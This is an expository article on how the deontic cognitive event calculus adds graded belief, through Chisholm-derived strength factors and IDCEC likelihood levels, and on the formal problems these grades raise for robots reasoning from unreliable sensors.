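# Degrees of belief in the deontic cognitive event calculus: strength factors, likelihood levels and ethical reasoning under uncertainty

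## The deontic cognitive event calculus and the trouble with all-or-nothing belief

The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) is a formal logic in which a computer program can prove statements about what an agent perceives, knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and their colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute use it to build machines whose ethical decisions come with proofs that another program can check. In the original calculus, an agent either believes a proposition or does not, which suits logic puzzles better than robots with unreliable sensors. Since 2017 the group has been adding ordered grades of belief, so that an agent can hold one proposition as certain and another as only more likely than not, without assigning a probability to either. It is still unclear whether these grades let a reasoner that works by proof handle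 unreliable perception and uncertain outcomes.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Strength Factors*, proposed five grades of belief, adapted from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm's theory of knowledge. Between 2020 and 2023 the group reworked the grades as "likelihoods". Giancola (2023), in the doctoral dissertation *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, built them into a new logic, the inductive deontic cognitive event calculus (IDCEC), with a program that searches for proofs in it. Another Rensselaer dissertation, *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty* (2026), applied graded belief to planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal.

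### What the calculus can express

DCEC is a typed quantified modal logic. "Quantified" means a formula can be about all things or some things, as in "every door is locked". "Modal" means the language has operators, such as "knows that", which apply to whole formulae. "Typed" means each term has a declared sort, such as agent, moment, event or action.

The part of the language that describes the physical world comes from the event calculus, an older logic for common-sense reasoning about change. A *fluent* is a state of affairs that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as a trolley being at a certain point on a track. Events happen at moments and initiate or terminate fluents. Once initiated, a fluent holds until an event terminates it. A program can therefore use a starting position and a rule of motion to prove that a runaway trolley will be at position 23 at moment 23 unless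 somebody acts.

The calculus then adds operators for mental states and duties. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) gives the full list, which also includes desire and common knowledge. Six of these operators matter most for what follows.

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | agent a perceives at moment t that φ |
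| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | at t, if φ, then a ought to see to it that χ |

In the last row, χ states that some action happens, or that it does not. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, has an unconditional "it ought to be that", which leads to well-known contradictions. The two-place operator includes a condition to block them.

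Treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate of first-order logic is simpler than treating it as a modal operator, but it leads to contradictions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) give an example in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. An agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe owns the knife. First-order logic allows one name to replace another when both refer to the same thing, so "Moe" can replace "the owner of the knife" in what the agent knows. The agent then both knows and does not know that Moe is the killer. DCEC prevents this by blocking the substitution inside a modal operator.

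Operators can also nest, which is how the calculus represents one mind's view of another. In *Strength Factors* Govindarajulu and Bringsjord offer this formula:

∃t < now : B(john, now, P(mary, t, holds(raining, t)))

The formula means that there is an earlier moment t such that John now believes that Mary perceived at t that it was raining at t.

Proofs in DCEC use natural deduction, the step-by-step style of reasoning taught in logic courses, with all the standard rules of first-order logic. Each modal operator gets its meaning entirely from its inference rules, not from the possible worlds that most modal logics use to interpret "knows" and "believes".

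### From a percept to an intention

Those rules are called inference schemata. A schema lets a program derive one formula from certain others, and a checker can confirm mechanically that each use fits the pattern. A robot uses four of these schemata to reason from its sensor input to its actions.

The official DCEC schema for perception makes it common knowledge among all agents that whoever perceives φ knows φ. In practice, a program can infer K(a, t, φ) directly from P(a, t, φ). *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017), which uses DCEC in a meeting room that tracks what its occupants believe, lists this inference as a derived rule.

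Knowledge yields truth. From K(a, t, φ) a program may infer φ itself, as a plain fact about the world.

Belief is closed under proof. If an agent believes every formula in a set Γ, and φ follows from Γ, then the agent believes φ at that moment and at every later one. John, who believes that Mary perceived rain, therefore also believes that Mary knew it was raining, and that it was raining. We can't infer from this that it was raining, because the calculus has a schema for inferring φ from knowledge of φ but none for inferring it from belief. A parallel schema closes knowledge under proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that people do not reason this thoroughly, and defend the idealisation as a better fit for organisations and other deliberate actors. It has a side effect that matters for robots. Since φ follows from φ, an agent that has once believed something never stops believing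 it, and no schema removes a belief.

The remaining schema turns duty into intention:

from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ))

The agent must believe that the condition holds, believe that it has a duty under that condition, and actually have the duty. It then knows that it intends χ, and because whatever is known is true, it does intend χ. In their double-effect paper, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord applied this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. They added the agent's duty to save both people to the knowledge base, the set of formulae from which the agent reasons. Since the agent knew what situation it was in and believed it had the duty, it followed that the agent intended that neither person die. They needed that intention to test whether the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts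 with both good and bad results, would permit diverting the trolley onto a third person.

The condition φ appears in this schema only as something the agent believes. Whether φ is true makes no difference to the inference.

### Two sensors that disagree

Suppose that a robot r has a camera and a radar, and let φ state that a certain person is inside a certain building at one fixed moment. (Fixing the moment rules out the innocent explanation that the person walked out between the two readings.) The camera delivers φ and the radar delivers its negation, ¬φ. With both readings in the knowledge base as percepts, the proof is short:

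1. P(r, t, φ), from the camera.
2. P(r, t, ¬φ), from the radar.
3. K(r, t, φ), from line 1, because perception yields knowledge.
4. K(r, t, ¬φ), from line 2, for the same reason.
5. φ, from line 3, because knowledge yields truth.
6. ¬φ, from line 4, likewise.
7. ψ, from lines 5 and 6, where ψ is any formula at all.

The move to line 7 is valid in every classical logic. φ entails "φ or ψ", and since φ is false by line 6, ψ follows. ψ can be any statement, even one unrelated to the evidence. If ψ is "r ought to demolish the building", the program can prove it, and can equally prove that r ought not to demolish the building. Checking whether an action is permissible doesn't help either, because every action is now both obligatory and forbidden.

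Because knowledge implies truth, lines 5 and 6 are statements about the world, so the contradiction is not confined to r's beliefs. If the same knowledge base holds several agents' mental states, a faulty sensor on one robot makes every conclusion about all of them unreliable.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, call inconsistency "a virtual guarantee" where many artificial agents sense and report. Even a single device can produce an inconsistency. In their military scenario, a software bug causes a low-flying drone scanning someone in a doorway to conclude that the person is both inside and not inside.

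A defender of DCEC has several replies that do not involve grading belief. One is that "perceives" is a success word, like "sees that". A radar that gets it wrong has not perceived anything, so line 2 should never have entered the knowledge base. This keeps the schema true by definition but does not help the engineer, because someone must still decide which formula to write down when a signal arrives, without knowing whether the signal is accurate.

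Another reply is to treat each sensor as a separate agent that makes reports. Under DCEC's schema for testimony, if s tells h that φ, then h believes that s believes φ. Two conflicting reports then cause no contradiction, because r believes only that the camera believes one thing and the radar another. But the basic schemata offer no general way to derive a belief about the building from these beliefs. So the robot completely trusts a reading written as a percept, but learns nothing about the world from one written as a report unless somebody adds a rule about whom to trust.

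Percepts could instead produce beliefs but not knowledge, as they do in the cut-down version of DCEC that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use in *Strength Factors*. The opposed readings then give B(r, t, φ) and B(r, t, ¬φ), which contradict each other as beliefs but don't put a contradiction into the facts. Because belief is closed under proof, however, r believes everything, including the condition attached to every duty it has. In the full calculus, the schema for obligations would then apply to all those duties at once. A robot with one duty to demolish the building if it holds only attackers, and another to send in medics if it holds wounded civilians, would intend to do both.

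Some logicians would object to line 7. Relevance logics require a proof's premises to bear on its conclusion, partly to stop a contradiction from proving everything. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2018), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, did not use them when extending DCEC to "what if" statements, partly because the usual tests of relevance become unclear once a language has equality and operators for mental states, and partly because most such systems rest on possible worlds. Even a relevance logic that worked here would only limit what the robot could infer from the contradiction, and the robot would still need another way to decide which sensor to believe.

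### A single false reading

A robot can go wrong without any contradiction arising, and this may be the more worrying case because nothing signals the error. In the same 2021 scenario, a soldier's wall-penetrating radar picks up two people in a disused hospital who seem to be assembling a weapon. They are civilians, and the "weapon" is a car engine. Bringsjord and colleagues handle the case with graded beliefs, but plain DCEC would treat it differently. Let α be "there are attackers in the building and no civilians", and suppose that the robot r has a standing duty to destroy the building if α. The radar reading enters as P(r, t, α). Then r knows α, from which it follows in DCEC that α is true and that r believes it. If r also believes that it has the duty, it intends to destroy the building.

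A proof checker would accept every line. Bringsjord and colleagues correctly stress that each action of their artificial agents rests on formally verified inferences, but the verification starts only once a formula exists, so it does not cover the step from radar echo to formula. The 2021 paper responds that automated reasoning "only starts in earnest after the transduction of sense data into formulae", and admits to taking liberties in assuming that good perception was available. This is a fair division of labour between research fields, but with all-or-nothing belief, the proof can be no more reliable than the worst percept it uses, and nothing in the proof identifies that percept.

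Worse, the robot cannot recover. In the scenario, the repaired drone later looks through a window and sees the civilians. For an agent in DCEC, this observation is a percept of ¬α about the same moment at which it already knows α, and knowledge, like belief, persists. Learning the truth therefore leads the robot into the contradiction described in the previous section, which it did not face before.

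Missing information does much less harm in DCEC than a wrong percept. Bringsjord and colleagues tested their robot PERI.2 on Meta-Forms, a puzzle in which the player uses picture clues to work out where nine coloured shapes go on a three-by-three board. In clear air, the robot proved where the blue square belonged and put it there. When a fog machine hid three of the clues, it found no proof, gained no knowledge and could not solve the puzzle. Failing this way is often tolerable for an ethical reasoner. IDCEC addresses the problem of wrong percepts by letting perception yield only a belief one level short of certainty.

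### What a robot can be unsure of

A robot can make perceptual errors, and it can also be unsure what is around it, what its own action will cause, and what other agents believe.

DCEC can express some doubt about what is there. An agent can withhold judgement, believing neither φ nor ¬φ, and it can believe a disjunction. For example, the robot PERI.2 at one point believes that the blue square is at location 1, 2, 4 or 5. This belief records the robot's ignorance accurately but does not distinguish among the four locations. If a partly obscured clue made location 4 much more plausible than the others, plain DCEC could not record that difference without having PERI.2 believe outright that the square is at location 4.

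The calculus treats the results of actions as certain. In the trolley simulations, each death counts as −1 and throwing the switch always diverts the trolley. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their formalization is "devoid of any mechanisms for handling uncertainty". Under one schema, if an agent intends an action to happen, the agent perceives it happening. Since perception implies knowledge and knowledge implies truth, every action an agent intends gets done. Their 2018 paper notes that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions, a large omission for a robot whose gripper can slip. The schema that produces intentions from duties also doesn't include the probability of success. This is in tension with their 2017 argument that an intention must depend on the perceived probability of success as well as on value. They observed that most rational people do not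 intend to win a million dollars, however much they would like to, because they know the chance is remote.

An agent can be certain about the current state but uncertain about the effects of an action, or the reverse. *Towards automated planning and goal recognition under qualitative uncertainty* therefore distinguishes an agent's information about its initial state from its information about the effects of its actions.

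Other minds are the hardest case, and DCEC's nested operators are meant to represent them. *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition*, a web page from the group's RAIR Lab, describes a task in which one agent may push a red button only if it believes that a second agent agrees to push it. Giancola begins with a road junction where your light has just turned green and a driver on your left, whose light has turned red, is speeding up. You have the right of way, but you wait because you judge it highly likely that the other car will go through. Nobody in that position calculates a frequency from records of drivers who accelerated toward red lights, and for beliefs about beliefs it is unclear what one would count. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example "I believe that Jack believes that φ", for which precise numbers are hard to get. In such cases, they propose comparing how easily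 an agent can prove each of two statements from what it already has.

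## Five strength factors built on Chisholm's notion of reasonable belief

In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rank beliefs by three criteria, one of which is ease of proof. Their method of turning the ranking into named grades comes from Roderick Chisholm (1916–1999), a philosopher at Brown University. Chisholm defined every grade of justification without using numbers, by comparing how reasonable different attitudes toward a proposition are for a person, given the evidence that person has at the time.

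### Believing, disbelieving and withholding

Chisholm held that a person who has considered a proposition can believe it, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or withhold judgement by doing neither. A theist believes that God exists, an atheist disbelieves it and an agnostic withholds judgement.

Chisholm explained what makes one attitude more reasonable than another by appealing to every thinking person's duties to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. A person could fulfil the first duty by believing everything, or the second by believing nothing, so the more reasonable attitude is the one that better serves both together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* gives the example of a small furry animal with a tail, too far away to identify. Believing that it is a dog is more reasonable than believing that it isn't, but withholding judgment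 is more reasonable than either.

In the second edition of his *Theory of Knowledge* (1977), Chisholm defined five grades. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- *Some presumption in its favour*: believing the proposition is more reasonable than disbelieving it. The Pope is in Rome on most days, so it is more reasonable to believe than to deny that he will be there on 5 October five years from now. Withholding is more reasonable still.
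- *Acceptable*: withholding is not more reasonable than believing. If something looks red to you in odd lighting, believing that it is red may be exactly as reasonable as withholding.
- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: believing is more reasonable than withholding. You saw the President in Washington yesterday, and he spends most of his time there, so you ought to believe that he is there today. (A jury's standard is different: it asks whether any reasonable explanation other than guilt remains.)
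- *Evident*: the proposition is beyond reasonable doubt, and anything more reasonable to believe is certain. Chisholm held that a person can know only what is evident to them.
- *Certain*: the proposition is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable to believe. Chisholm put in this class some truths of logic and mathematics, and propositions about how things appear to a person.

The two highest grades involve comparing different propositions. Chisholm's relation allows this because it can hold between an attitude to one proposition and an attitude to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* explains.

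Chisholm's scale changed from one edition of *Theory of Knowledge* to the next. In 1966 the top grade was "evident", defined as Chisholm later defined "certain". By 1989 he had thirteen levels. *Rodericka M. Chisholma Theory of Knowledge nareszcie po polsku* (Dębowski, 1994) lists them from certain (6) through counterbalanced (0) down to certainly false (−6). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite the third edition, from 1989, but their five grades have the names and definitions of the 1977 edition.

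In the 1977 book Chisholm left "more reasonable than" undefined and explained it only informally, through the two duties. In later work he dropped the duties, renamed the relation "epistemically preferable" and defined it by intrinsic value. Believing one proposition is preferable to believing another when the first belief, combined with the person's evidence, is better in itself than the second combined with the same evidence. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in the Gifford Lectures' *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, objects that this tells us very little if nobody can specify the kind of value. For example, it barely explains why someone who looks out of the window and sees a tiger lily has more warrant for believing "I see a tiger lily" than "I see a tiger". A theorem prover can't use the relation at all until somebody supplies a way to compute it.

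### The grades in symbols

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write φ ≻ ψ for "φ is more reasonable than ψ", always for a particular agent at a particular moment. (Bringsjord and colleagues later adapted the relation to settings with several agents.) They require three things of it, all of which are also true of "taller than":

- No formula is more reasonable than itself.
- If φ ≻ ψ, then ψ ≻ φ is false.
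- If φ ≻ ψ and ψ ≻ χ, then φ ≻ χ. This property is transitivity.

Withholding needs no new operator, because the language can already express it:

W(a, t, φ) = ¬B(a, t, φ) ∧ ¬B(a, t, ¬φ)

The five strength factors are listed below, with Bφ and Wφ short for B(a, t, φ) and W(a, t, φ). A superscript marks the grade, so B³(a, t, φ) means that φ is beyond reasonable doubt for a at t.

| Grade | Name | Condition | In words |
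|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | not (Wφ ≻ Bφ) | Withholding is not more reasonable than believing |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Bφ ≻ B¬φ | Believing is more reasonable than disbelieving |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Bφ ≻ Wφ | Believing is more reasonable than withholding |
| 4 | Evident | Grade 3, and for every ψ, if Bψ ≻ Bφ then ψ is certain | Only certainties are more reasonable to believe |
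| 5 | Certain | Grade 3, and there is no ψ with Bψ ≻ Bφ | Nothing is more reasonable to believe |

The table gives "evident" in Chisholm's wording, which differs in one word from the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print.

They prove that a proposition that has one grade also has every lower grade. Two of the four steps down the scale follow from the definitions alone. If φ is certain, nothing is more reasonable to believe, so φ automatically meets the extra condition for "evident". If φ is evident, it is beyond reasonable doubt by definition.

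For the other two steps, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add conditions on how ≻ applies to beliefs, beyond the three general requirements. The step from grade 3 to grade 2 requires that whenever believing is more reasonable than withholding, it is also more reasonable than disbelieving. The step from grade 2 to grade 1 requires that whenever believing is more reasonable than disbelieving, withholding is not more reasonable than believing.

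The assumption behind the step from 2 to 1 departs from Chisholm, who ranked the two lowest grades the other way round. For Chisholm, the proposition about the Pope has some presumption in its favour but isn't acceptable, because withholding is the best attitude. That combination is impossible in system S. Chisholm's own principle goes in the opposite direction: if withholding is not more reasonable than believing, then believing is more reasonable than disbelieving. Adopting both principles would make grades 1 and 2 always apply to the same propositions, leaving four grades instead of five.

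The reversal also changes the meaning of the bottom grade. Suppose that an agent has no more reason to expect heads than tails, and that withholding belief is no better than believing either. "Heads" and "tails" are then both acceptable in system S and neither has a presumption in its favour, a case that Chisholm's principle excludes.

A Chisholmian would naturally object that the change is more than a detail, at least for robots, because weak evidence is what makes withholding attractive. A radar echo that slightly favours "there are attackers in the building" resembles the case of the Pope. A robot that follows Chisholm can find this claim more reasonable to believe than to deny and still withhold judgment. Under the 2017 conditions, withholding is no longer the better attitude once the evidence favours attackers.

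### Three ways to compare two formulae

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define ≻ with three clauses so that a program could in principle compute Chisholm's relation. An agent comparing φ with ψ uses the first clause that applies.

1. *Probability.* If the agent has a probability for each formula, the more probable one is more reasonable.
2. *Proof cost.* If it lacks a probability for at least one of them but can prove both from its knowledge base Γ, the one with the cheaper proof is more reasonable.
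3. *Distance.* Otherwise, the agent considers how far it would have to change Γ in order to prove each formula. If Γ₁ is the closest consistent knowledge base that proves φ, and Γ₂ is the closest that proves ψ, then φ ≻ ψ exactly when δ(Γ, Γ₁) < δ(Γ, Γ₂), where δ measures the distance between two knowledge bases.

The designers of System S describe it as based on both probability theory and proof theory. Because of the grades, an agent does not need a probability for everything, but any probabilities it has take precedence over proofs. A purely qualitative system was possible, since Backman (1992) had already described one in *Epistemically-Qualified Judgment* for judgements such as "it is almost certain that" and "it is doubtful that".

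The proof-cost clause is the hardest of the three to justify. Valid steps preserve truth, so if the premises are true, a conclusion reached in a hundred valid steps is as certain to be true as one reached in two. Ranking the shorter proof higher makes more sense for a reasoner that has limited time or might make mistakes than for the ideal reasoner of DCEC, which believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

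Distinct clauses let an agent explain itself without quoting probabilities. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch how an agent that acts because it believes φ might do this. Its short explanation is that believing φ was more reasonable than believing ¬φ. If the user wants more, the agent can give the clause that settled the comparison: φ was more probable, had an easier proof, or required less revision of what the agent already believed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have not developed the explanations further.

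### Alice, Bob and the gun

The worked example of the distance clause is a murder at time t₃. A detective, s, believes that either Alice or Bob did it. The detective also knows that whoever owned a particular gun at t₃ committed the murder, and that Alice owned the gun at an earlier time, t₀. All of this counts as certain.

These facts do not settle the case, since they leave open whether Alice still owned the gun at t₃. To prove that she is the murderer, the detective must add something to Γ:

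- Θ₁: Alice's ownership of the gun did not change between t₀ and t₃.

With Θ₁ in place, Alice owned the gun at t₃, the owner at t₃ committed the murder, and so Alice did it. To prove that she is innocent, the detective needs a different addition:

- Θ₂: something happened between t₀ and t₃ that ended Alice's ownership and made Bob the owner. She might have sold him the gun, for example.

Θ₂ is more complex than Θ₁ because it must introduce an event and its effects. Γ ∪ Θ₁ is therefore closer to Γ than Γ ∪ Θ₂ is, when distance is based on the complexity of the added formulae. Believing that Alice is the murderer is more reasonable than believing that she isn't, so "Alice is the murderer" has grade 2, some presumption in its favour.

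For the other verdict, the detective becomes certain that Alice's ownership did not change. Γ now proves that s believes Alice to be the murderer, so the distance is δ(Γ, Γ) = 0. Withholding would require proving both that s does not believe Alice guilty and that s does not believe her innocent. Γ proves neither, so the detective would have to change it. Believing is therefore closer to Γ than withholding, and "Alice is the murderer" rises to grade 3, beyond reasonable doubt.

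The example shows how an agent can lean one way without any probabilities, and how learning a missing fact can strengthen the belief. It also shows how little the leaning depends on the facts of the case. Θ₁ would be equally simple whether the interval between t₀ and t₃ was ten minutes or thirty years. If Alice were a licensed gun dealer who sells most of her stock within a week, the detective could add that information to Γ, but a measure based only on the complexity of the additions would still favour the story in which nothing happened unless the new information made a sale easier to prove.

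Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also assume that Θ₁ and Θ₂ are the only additions allowed. Without that restriction, one could easily prove any conclusion by adding the conclusion itself. "Alice is the murderer" and "Alice is not the murderer" are about equally complex, so the presumption against Alice would nearly vanish. Much of the case therefore depends on which additions are allowed.

### Ranking what the agent knows to be false

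The distance clause can also rank counterfactuals, which are statements the agent is sure are false. An agent may need counterfactuals to explain its actions, as when a robot tells its owner what it would have done if the door had been open. Probability cannot rank them, because the agent assigns them all a probability of zero.

Suppose that a robot knows that at noon the door was not open and the corridor was not flooded. To find out which of the two is the more reasonable supposition, it looks for the closest consistent knowledge base in which the door was open, and the closest in which the corridor was flooded. For the door, it may only have to drop one fact and add another. For the flood, it may have to add a burst pipe and drop a whole series of dry floor readings. The first change is smaller, so "the door was open" is more reasonable than "the corridor was flooded", even though the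 robot rejects both. (For this to work, a tie at zero has to count as having no probabilities. If the robot stopped at the probability clause, neither supposition would come out ahead.)

This puts counterfactuals in order, which is not quite the same as grading them on the five-point scale, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it as giving them uncertainty values. To have grade 2, "the door was open" would need to be more reasonable than "the door was not open". But the robot can prove that the door was not open at a distance of zero, while proving that it was open requires a change. A known falsehood is always less reasonable than its negation, so it can't reach grade 2 or, by the theorem, any higher grade. The ranking is still useful for choosing the least far-fetched counterfactual, as long as nobody reads the result as a degree of belief.

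### Do the clauses fit the requirements?

The theorem about higher and lower grades holds for any relation that meets the stated conditions. The relation that the three clauses define need not meet them, and three formulae are enough to show this.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to φ and 0.4 to ψ, and has no probability for χ. It can't prove any of the three. It would have to change its knowledge base by a distance of 3 to prove φ, 1 to prove ψ and 2 to prove χ.

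| Comparison | Clause that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ | Probability, 0.6 against 0.4 | φ ≻ ψ |
| ψ and χ | Distance, 1 against 2 | ψ ≻ χ |
| χ and φ | Distance, 2 against 3 | χ ≻ φ |

The agent's comparisons form a cycle. By transitivity, the top two rows give φ ≻ χ, but the bottom row gives χ ≻ φ, and the requirements don't allow both. If the three formulae were rival explanations of a radar echo, the agent would find each less reasonable than one of the others, so it would have no best explanation.

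These numbers are plausible, because a likely event can still need a long description, which would give it a high probability and a large distance. A designer could prevent the circle by choosing δ so that a more probable formula always needs a smaller change. That would be a real restriction, because the complexity of formulae does not particularly tend to follow their probability. The designer could instead make the agent use a single clause for a whole set of rivals, but the agent would then ignore all the probabilities in the set whenever one rival lacks one.

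Transitivity fails in a milder way for formulae that the agent can prove. Suppose that it can prove φ at a cost of 1, χ at 2 and ψ at 3, and that it assigns probability 1 to both φ and ψ but no probability to χ. Comparisons with χ therefore use cost, which gives φ ≻ χ and χ ≻ ψ. Transitivity then requires φ ≻ ψ, but φ and ψ are compared by probability, and they tie.

### Beliefs have contents, and withholding does not

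A mismatch between the grades and the probability clause has larger consequences for unreliable perception. The agent's probabilities apply to first-order formulae about the world, such as "the person is inside the building". The definitions of the grades compare formulae about the agent's own attitudes, such as "r believes that the person is inside the building". These formulae have no probability because they contain a modal operator. On a literal reading, an agent could therefore never use the probability clause to assign a grade.

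Govindarajulu and Bringsjord clearly intend something more generous. In their lottery with a trillion tickets, they compare the probability that a ticket wins with the probability that it loses, and conclude that "this ticket will lose" has grade 2. They therefore compare two beliefs by the probabilities of their contents. In the counterfactual case, they likewise use distances to statements about the world, not to beliefs in those statements.

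This reading works for grade 2, where both sides of the comparison are beliefs, but not for withholding. To withhold on φ is to believe neither φ nor ¬φ, and no single statement about the world has a probability that could represent that. An agent therefore can't use probability to compare believing with withholding, which it must do for grade 3 and therefore for every higher grade. It has to use proof cost or distance instead, as the detective did in the second murder verdict.

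So any probability above one half is enough for grade 2, but no probability is enough for grade 3. A robot that is 51 per cent sure that a building is empty and one that is almost certain of it get the same grade from their probabilities, even though this difference matters most for an ethical decision. A designer could add a threshold, for example that believing is more reasonable than withholding belief when the probability is above 0.95, but that would be a new assumption, and someone would have to justify the number.

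### Is there room to withhold?

Withholding conflicts with another of the paper's conditions. To keep beliefs consistent, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require that an agent believe φ if and only if it does not believe ¬φ. It is sensible to require that an agent that believes φ not also believe ¬φ. But the condition also requires an agent that does not believe ¬φ to believe φ.

Read literally, this means that an agent must believe either each proposition it can consider or its negation, so it can never withhold judgment. Before learning whether Alice kept the gun, the detective would have to believe her guilty or believe her innocent. Grades 1 and 3 would then compare believing with an attitude that no consistent agent can have. Probably only the "only if" direction was needed. Keeping that direction and dropping the other preserves consistency and restores Chisholm's three attitudes.

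Even then, the distance clause doesn't guarantee that the conditions on belief hold. Suppose the smallest change that would make an agent believe φ has size 2, the smallest that would make it believe ¬φ has size 3, and the smallest that would make it withhold has size 1. Then believing φ is more reasonable than disbelieving it, but withholding is more reasonable than believing it. This is the case of the Pope again, which the conditions were meant to exclude. The agent has grade 2 without grade 1, so the theorem fails for it. Chisholm's original order of the two grades would accommodate this agent.

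### One word in the definition of "evident"

The printed definition of "evident" uses "there is a" where Chisholm's uses "every". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require that φ be beyond reasonable doubt and that, if there is a ψ that is more reasonable to believe than φ, the agent be certain of ψ. In conversation we would probably take that to cover any such ψ, but a theorem prover requires the quantifier's scope to be exact. If the condition is formalized as "there is a ψ such that, if ψ is more reasonable than φ, then ψ is certain", it is always satisfied, because φ itself can serve as ψ. No formula is more reasonable than itself, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true. Everything beyond reasonable doubt would then be evident, and grades 3 and 4 would merge.

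Chisholm's definition has the universal form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 1977 wording as "for any i", and Dascal and Amir's *Inadequacies of Chisholm's Definitions of the Evident* gives it as "for every i". The correction is easy, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably meant the universal form.

Philosophers noticed a problem with the corrected definition long before anyone tried to program it. Chisholm held that being evident does not come in degrees. Dascal and Amir reply with one of Chisholm's own claims, that a proposition can be evident and false. For example, it may be evident to someone that there is a cat on the roof, which is true, and that the sun is moving around us in the sky, which is false. Since only truths can be known, the belief about the cat seems more reasonable. But it isn't certain, because "I take there to be a cat on the roof" is more reasonable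 still. So one evident proposition is more reasonable than another without being certain, which the definition does not allow.

The difficulty becomes acute in system S, because probabilities and distances are so fine-grained. Suppose a robot considers only three propositions, all beyond reasonable doubt, with probabilities of 1, 0.999 and 0.998. The first is certain. The second is evident, because only a certain proposition ranks above it. The third is not evident, because the second ranks above it and is not certain. If the robot then learns something unrelated with a probability of 0.9995, the proposition at 0.999 drops from evident to beyond reasonable doubt, although the evidence for it has not changed.

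The definition of "certain" has a similar problem. Where probabilities are missing, the formula with the simpler proof is more reasonable, so a conclusion that takes many steps is less reasonable than its premises and can't be certain. System S's rule for passing grades along a proof contradicts this, because it makes a conclusion certain whenever all its premises are.

### What the definitions leave to be chosen

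Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present *Strength Factors* as work in progress. They leave open which probability function, method of scoring proofs and measure of distance ≻ should use. In the murder example, they assume only that any reasonable syntactic measure would rate Θ₂ as more complex than Θ₁. They list defining and testing candidates for these functions among the easier remaining tasks.

That seems optimistic. A function that counts proof steps or added symbols is easy to write, but it is harder to find functions that work together without producing circles, compare believing with withholding sensibly, and match our judgements about which beliefs are reasonable. To use the theorem about higher and lower grades, a designer would have to prove that the chosen functions satisfy its conditions.

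Govindarajulu and Bringsjord list computing distance among the hard problems. The agent must find the smallest combination of additions and removals that makes a formula provable and keeps the knowledge base consistent, which requires ruling out every smaller combination. For first-order logic, no procedure can determine for every formula whether a proof exists, so a program can search for a proof of φ indefinitely without determining whether to keep looking or move on to the distance clause. No procedure can always determine consistency either, because a knowledge base is consistent only if no proof of a contradiction exists. A practical reasoner would have to stop searching at some point and use the smallest change found so far, so the grade of a belief would depend partly on how long the program had run.

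## Eleven likelihood levels and how perception and testimony assign them

IDCEC replaces most of that machinery with a simpler method, in which the level of a new belief depends on where the belief came from. The belief that a door is open, for example, gets a different level if a robot sees the door than if somebody tells it. The robot doesn't have to measure how far its knowledge base is from one that proves φ. Giancola named the framework "cognitive likelihood", and in 2024 Bringsjord and colleagues published the scale with a selection of its rules.

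### The scale

IDCEC adds a graded belief operator, B^σ(a, t, φ), to DCEC. It means that agent a believes φ at moment t with likelihood level σ, a whole number from −5 to 5.

| Level | Wording | 2017 grade with the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | Certain |
| 4 | Evident | Evident |
| 3 | Overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| 2 | Likely | Some presumption in favour |
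| 1 | More likely than not | Acceptable |
| 0 | Counterbalanced | |
| −1 | More unlikely than not | |
| −2 | Unlikely | |
| −3 | Overwhelmingly unlikely, or beyond reasonable belief | |
| −4 | Evidently not | |
| −5 | Certainly not | |

The top three grades keep their names and numbers, but "acceptable" is gone. An agent with no reason to prefer heads to tails used to find both acceptable, which was odd. That agent now holds "heads" at level 0.

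The negative levels express disbelief, and a simple equivalence ties them to the positive ones:

B^σ(a, t, ¬φ) if and only if B^−σ(a, t, φ)

If a robot finds it likely that a building is not empty, it finds it unlikely that the building is empty. Bringsjord and colleagues include this equivalence in the background knowledge for their drone scenario. *Novel Intensional Defeasible Reasoning for AI* (Giancola, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2022) likewise treats each negative level as the negation of its positive counterpart.

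The 2017 theorem that a higher grade implies every lower grade can't hold across a scale with negative levels. If level 4 implied every level below it, an agent that found φ evident would also believe φ at level −4, which is equivalent to finding ¬φ evident. At best, the theorem could hold among the positive levels.

Level 0 also differs from withholding. In system S, an agent withholds judgement on φ by believing neither φ nor ¬φ, whereas B⁰(a, t, φ) is itself a belief. One of the background rules in the drone scenario assigns level 0 whenever an agent perceives neither φ nor ¬φ. This makes sense for a drone that has flown past and seen only a wall. But "counterbalanced" also seems to describe a robot whose two equally good sensors disagree. Level 0 doesn't distinguish these cases, although the drone needs to keep looking and the robot needs to find out which sensor is broken.

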